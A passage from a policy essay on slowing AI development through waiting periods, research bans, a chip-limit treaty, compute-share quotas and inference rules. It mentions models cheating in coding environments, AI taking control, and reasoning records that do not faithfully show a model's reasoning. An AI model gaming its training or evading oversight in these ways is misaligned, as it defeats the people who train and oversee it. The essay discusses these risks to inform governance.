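Still, short waits add up if they apply to every new model. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland would like a longer period, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström considers a case in which only six more generations of Claude are needed once self-improvement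 takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to speed up a program that the company uses both to serve customers and to train its next model. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge such cases.

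A waiting period would cover a new model that writes training data or RL environments for its successor, but an older model can often do this instead. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters rewrote web pages about as usefully as one 27 times larger. The wait would matter more for difficult reasoning examples and complex environments, where the strongest models are more likely to have an advantage.

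### Banning AI that builds AI

Some American politicians want a ban instead of a delay. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 summary of a bill by Sanders and Casar, proposes to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The summary doesn't mention research on training methods or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the sponsors' press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would halt AI's capacity to "develop new AI instead of humans".

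The phrase "instead of humans" is hard to turn into a rule. Companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up calculations. In Amodei's "full" recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Most current work falls between the two. A broad ban could cover ordinary coding assistants, but a company might get around a narrow one by having an employee approve each step.

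Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors do say in their press release that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI. A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it depends on a model's age, but someone still has to decide which uses count as research.

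The bill has not become law. Employees at leading AI companies have endorsed it, but as of September it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a separate bill to temporarily ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

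### Freedom, surveillance and lost benefits

A ban on teaching and publishing directly restricts free inquiry and makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the banned work is dangerous. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on research but accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary. Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions would last only while AI remained catastrophically dangerous and would hardly affect other fields, though they admit the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI.

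Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and inspect their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their stronger reply is that if research continues, ordinary computers may eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Governments would then have to monitor far more people or give up enforcing the cap.

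Restricting research could mean losing very large benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models and develop specialised medical ones, but they would lose the discoveries that more capable general models might make. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might accept that loss. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risk very small, and considers a pause undesirable and infeasible.

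### Would the work move abroad?

Daniel Castro, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says China is unlikely to follow if the United States stops developing advanced AI. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes this as an objection to the Sanders and Casar bill. Scher and colleagues largely agree that acting alone isn't enough. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after an American pause began, so they propose a treaty with China.

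Their draft is also meant to stop companies from dividing banned work between countries. If a company in one country hired a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work. This works only among countries that join and enforce the rules.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. The project also argues that racing ahead may not protect the American lead, because companies' security is too weak to keep a foreign government from stealing their models.

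This is a reasonable case for a temporary American slowdown, but not for a permanent ban by one country, because even on this estimate other countries would catch up.

### Safety research that also makes models better

Any of these rules would have to allow safety research, which often makes AI more capable too. For example, a training method that stops models from cheating in coding environments would make them more trustworthy, but it would also make them better programmers, because training would no longer reward fake solutions. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and thinks regulators would find it very hard to tell the two apart, partly because companies know much more about their own work than regulators do.

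It therefore suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. The share could start at about 5% and later rise to 25%. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost, but its competitors would also benefit from the published work.

Publication removes the incentive to cheat but also spreads any better training methods researchers find. That might be acceptable under a rule meant to slow competing American companies, but it would defeat the purpose of MIRI's treaty, which forbids publishing prohibited research because anyone could use the results to train more capable models in small training runs.

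## Could controls on how chips are used cover inference and reinforcement learning?

Nobody can recall a training method once it has been published, but people still need chips to use it. A rule on how chips are used could restrict training runs, experiments and data generation. It would cover reinforcement learning much better than a cap on single training runs does. Inference is harder to restrict, because a cluster too small to train a frontier model can still run hundreds of agents built on one.

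### The 16-chip limit

Besides its FLOP limits, MIRI's draft treaty would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 GB of memory on AI chips, to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast network connection or work together on one job. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above either limit. Private companies could still own the chips, and a small owner whose chips had to move to a larger data centre could use them remotely.

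Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long training would take. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit. At half their top 8-bit speed, 16 of them deliver

16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, the chips reach 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's threshold for monitoring training, in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP, its cap, in two years. Scher and colleagues call half speed realistic but optimistic, so a real run would probably take longer. They might later lower the limit to eight chips, though they expect even a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

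### What 16 chips can run

Suppose the owner of 16 H100s runs DeepSeek-V3 on them. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 GB, which fits easily within the memory limit. Training it would need several times as much memory, because the chips would also have to store the adjustments to each parameter.

Each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so assume they run at 10% of their top speed, which is within the range of 5 to 20% that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. The cluster then produces

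3.2×10^15 / 7.4×10^10 ≈ 43,000 tokens per second

or 3.7 billion tokens a day. That is enough for about 850 agents working around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. It would also supply 37 runs a day of 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. After a full year, the cluster would have performed about 10^23 operations, a tenth of what the treaty allows in a single training run.

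A lower limit would not solve this problem. By the same arithmetic, a limit that allowed only ten such agents would be about a fifth of one H100, and some gaming computers would exceed it. A limit on chips can make illegal training very slow while leaving plenty of capacity for inference.

### Telling training from inference

The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models in the larger facilities. This gives countries a reason to join, but inspectors must be able to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. They could use cameras and measure power and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could check by rerunning some of the declared work. If inspectors still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

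Connecting chips with slow cables is one way to allow inference but prevent large-scale training, at least with the methods of 2025. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange information about how to adjust its parameters, while chips that answer questions exchange much less. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good controls would take two to five years to develop.

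Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the developer discards half the attempts because the model can't learn from them, and generation runs at 10% of the chips' top speed while learning runs at 25%, generation takes about 63% of the chip time. The share can be even higher. In one run that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, inference used four times as much compute as training. They also note that machines need to exchange parameter updates less often in reinforcement learning, so slow cables between machines are a weaker safeguard against it than against pre-training.

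A chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning does much the same work as one that answers customers, but the text it produces is used to train a model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment because the first can improve later models, while the second mainly helps whoever pays for the answer. To tell them apart, an inspector has to find out how the text is used, which power and network measurements alone won't show.

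Scher and colleagues think inference is harder to control than training, because it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They write that controls on inference would be more invasive, and that checking could become impossible if models keep improving before a treaty takes effect.

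Some rules restrict chips based on who uses them, regardless of what they are used for. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any such data centre that gives those companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule treats a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. At half their top 8-bit speed, 760 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so this limit is far too high to enforce MIRI's cap. The rule does show that a government is willing to regulate rented compute, although ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it.

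### Dividing up a company's compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed regulating how AI companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with research. A company could move compute between these activities, but using more for reinforcement learning would leave less for the others.

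In November, two of the project's members published a simpler version. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share that a company uses for capabilities research, for example at 15%. Companies would log each job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They illustrate the idea with an invented company:

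| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer inference later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This accounting handles reinforcement learning well. The log would record whether the text from each inference job is used for training, so attempts generated to improve a model would count as capabilities work, as would generating or filtering training data. The totals are in chip time, adjusted for the type of chip, so slow text generation counts for all the time it occupies the chips, whereas a FLOP limit would count only the operations performed.

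The rule depends on honest classification, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define. They would count work that improves both safety and capability as capabilities research. On the proposal's website, they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

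### How much the shares would slow progress

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In such an explosion, AI systems that do AI research make AI improve extremely fast. They don't think a year is enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to set up stricter, longer-lasting rules.

Cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of it. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, this would slow research to about half its former speed if people do all the work and only their experiments lose compute. If AI systems do the work on the same chips, research would slow to about 23% of its former speed. The effect is therefore larger once AI has automated research, which is when the AI Futures Project most wants to slow research down.

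If regulators limit capabilities research to a fixed share of a company's compute, the amount it can use still grows as the company adds chips. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a July 2026 blog post, estimates that AI laboratories' compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a company that cut capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its compute would be back to the original amount after about 16 months. To hold the amount constant, regulators would have to cut the share to a third of its previous level every year, or limit the total number of chips.

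The August proposal includes a separate forecast for the 70% and 25% minimums. The forecast assumes that the minimums begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, and that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Even under these assumptions, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The project considers this a disadvantage because it expects the greatest danger later, when more capable models could also help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) raises a similar objection to pauses and recommends limits on research compute that change as models improve, plus a tax on deploying the most capable ones.

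### Data from before the rule and from customers

The AI Futures Project names several gaps in its plan. For example, a company could generate a large amount of training data before the rule takes effect and use it later. Auditors could record what data each company holds on the starting date, but they would still have to decide how much of it the company may use.

Customer inference is another weak point, because text a model writes for a customer can be good training data. An outside firm might generate data or reinforcement learning attempts and return them to the developer. The project would have companies promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean would instead let companies use some customer text, but count the compute that produced it as capabilities work.

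Even if companies followed these rules perfectly, their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. The minimum share of compute for customers also does not limit what customers do with it. Moving compute from training to customers could make it cheaper to run an agent for a long time, including one that attacks a computer network or helps another company train a model.

### What the shares would cost

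OpenAI spent about a quarter of its 2024 compute budget on inference, according to an Epoch AI estimate in the July blog post. The post's author guesses that the share has since risen to around half or more. For a company at that level, a 70% minimum is a much smaller change than for the invented company in Larsen and Dean's example. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so companies could probably sell the extra capacity. They would still lose compute for building better models, which they value highly because they expect today's models to look poor within a year.

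Safety research could also get its compute from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare this with taking compute from capabilities research. Cutting capabilities research also hurts customers, because better AI models arrive later, whereas cutting customers' compute reduces their service now without delaying new models. In one version of the economic model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

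This result is a reason to doubt that a slowdown is the best way to pay for safety research, but it depends on Gan's assumptions. The model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it excludes the long pauses MIRI wants. It also depends on how much danger each unit of safety research removes, which nobody knows.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a way to avoid accepting these drawbacks too early. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company would have an incentive to move compute to inference, new applications or safety only after it passed a threshold.

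If only American companies accept such limits, they also lose part of their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead if compute were limited, but probably not all of it, because slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy.

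### Rules for inference itself

Other proposals deal directly with how people run models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 possible measures by how soon they could be available.

| Availability | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, limiting request rates, restricting agents' tools, shutting a model off |
| Two to three years | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which model produced an answer |
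| Five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof of the same thing that keeps the model and the question secret |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

Ansari's rating of the 15 measures in the first row means that a large provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, often for billing or ordinary security. It doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the results. Counting tokens works well if the provider is honest, but a government that runs its own models could report false counts. Ansari found no measure adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. For a treaty between the United States and China, these measures could therefore only supplement inspections of the chips.

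Token counts would still be useful within one country. Providers already record how many tokens each request uses, and many count reasoning tokens separately. A regulator could require extra checks on any customer who used more than, say, 50 million tokens on one task. Deciding what counts as one task would be difficult, because an agent divides its work into many requests.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, identifies three problems and matches each with a rule:

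| Problem | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A model below a training threshold can match larger ones by reasoning for longer | Providers declare the most reasoning a user can request in one call to the model |
| Safety tests with a small token budget miss abilities that appear with a larger one | Test for dangerous abilities at the largest budget available to users |
| Auditors can't see a closed model's hidden reasoning | Keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request |

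DeepSeek-R1 is the poster's example of the first problem. It matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1, although its training compute was about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding all three rules to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and argues that none needs a research breakthrough.

Testing at the largest budget is the most useful of these rules, because it would directly correct the low scores that McFadyen and colleagues found with ordinary budgets. Declaring a maximum for each call is much weaker. If a model may use 100,000 tokens per call and an agent makes 500 calls, the agent can use 50 million tokens without exceeding the declared figure. Both the declaration and the test should therefore cover the whole task. *The Inference Gap* notes a different weakness in reasoning records, which is that a model's visible reasoning doesn't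 reliably show how it reached its answer.

None of the three rules limits inference. Under them, a regulator learns what a model can do when it runs for longer, but still has to decide whether to allow the longer runs.

### Privacy

Ansari points out that checking individual requests affects privacy much more than checking training runs does. Inference involves everyone who uses the model, not just the developer that trains it. People ask models about illnesses, legal disputes and business plans, and a government with access to those conversations could misuse them.

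Regulators can use token counts, customer identities and chip time to check most of a company's compute shares without reading the text. But somebody has to look at what an agent did to tell whether it used 100 million tokens to test its owner's network or to attack someone else's.

Companies already look for some kinds of misuse. OpenAI normally keeps records for this purpose for 30 days, but approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing. Dean and Larsen would respect such agreements by logging only token counts for those customers, not transcripts. A sensible compromise would be to count all token use but read very few transcripts, with closer checks on unusually long or risky work. Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to include. The draft treaty would allow monitoring there to rely more on automatic checks and less on foreign inspectors.

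### Models that people have already downloaded

Most measures for inference depend on a company that runs the model and can refuse a request, but someone who has downloaded the model can run it without that company. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may remain. For downloadable models, *The Inference Gap* proposes only that developers explain in the model's documentation what effect longer reasoning has. MIRI's draft treaty would limit only further training of these models.

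Limits on chips still have some effect. Ord argues that open weights matter less if a model needs a lot of inference to do its best work, because someone with the weights but few chips can't get the same results. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could run 850 agents, but a project that needed a million would have to use a registered facility, where inspectors could ask what the agents were for. But Ord also expects growth in inference to reduce the need for huge, power-intensive data centres, which would make the chips harder to find.

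This protection is weakest against someone who needs only a few good answers. Even eight H100s could run a smaller public model such as gpt-oss-120B, which takes up about 120 GB at one byte per parameter. If a model that size could cause a catastrophe, no practical limit on chips would stop people from running it. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before anyone creates such a model.
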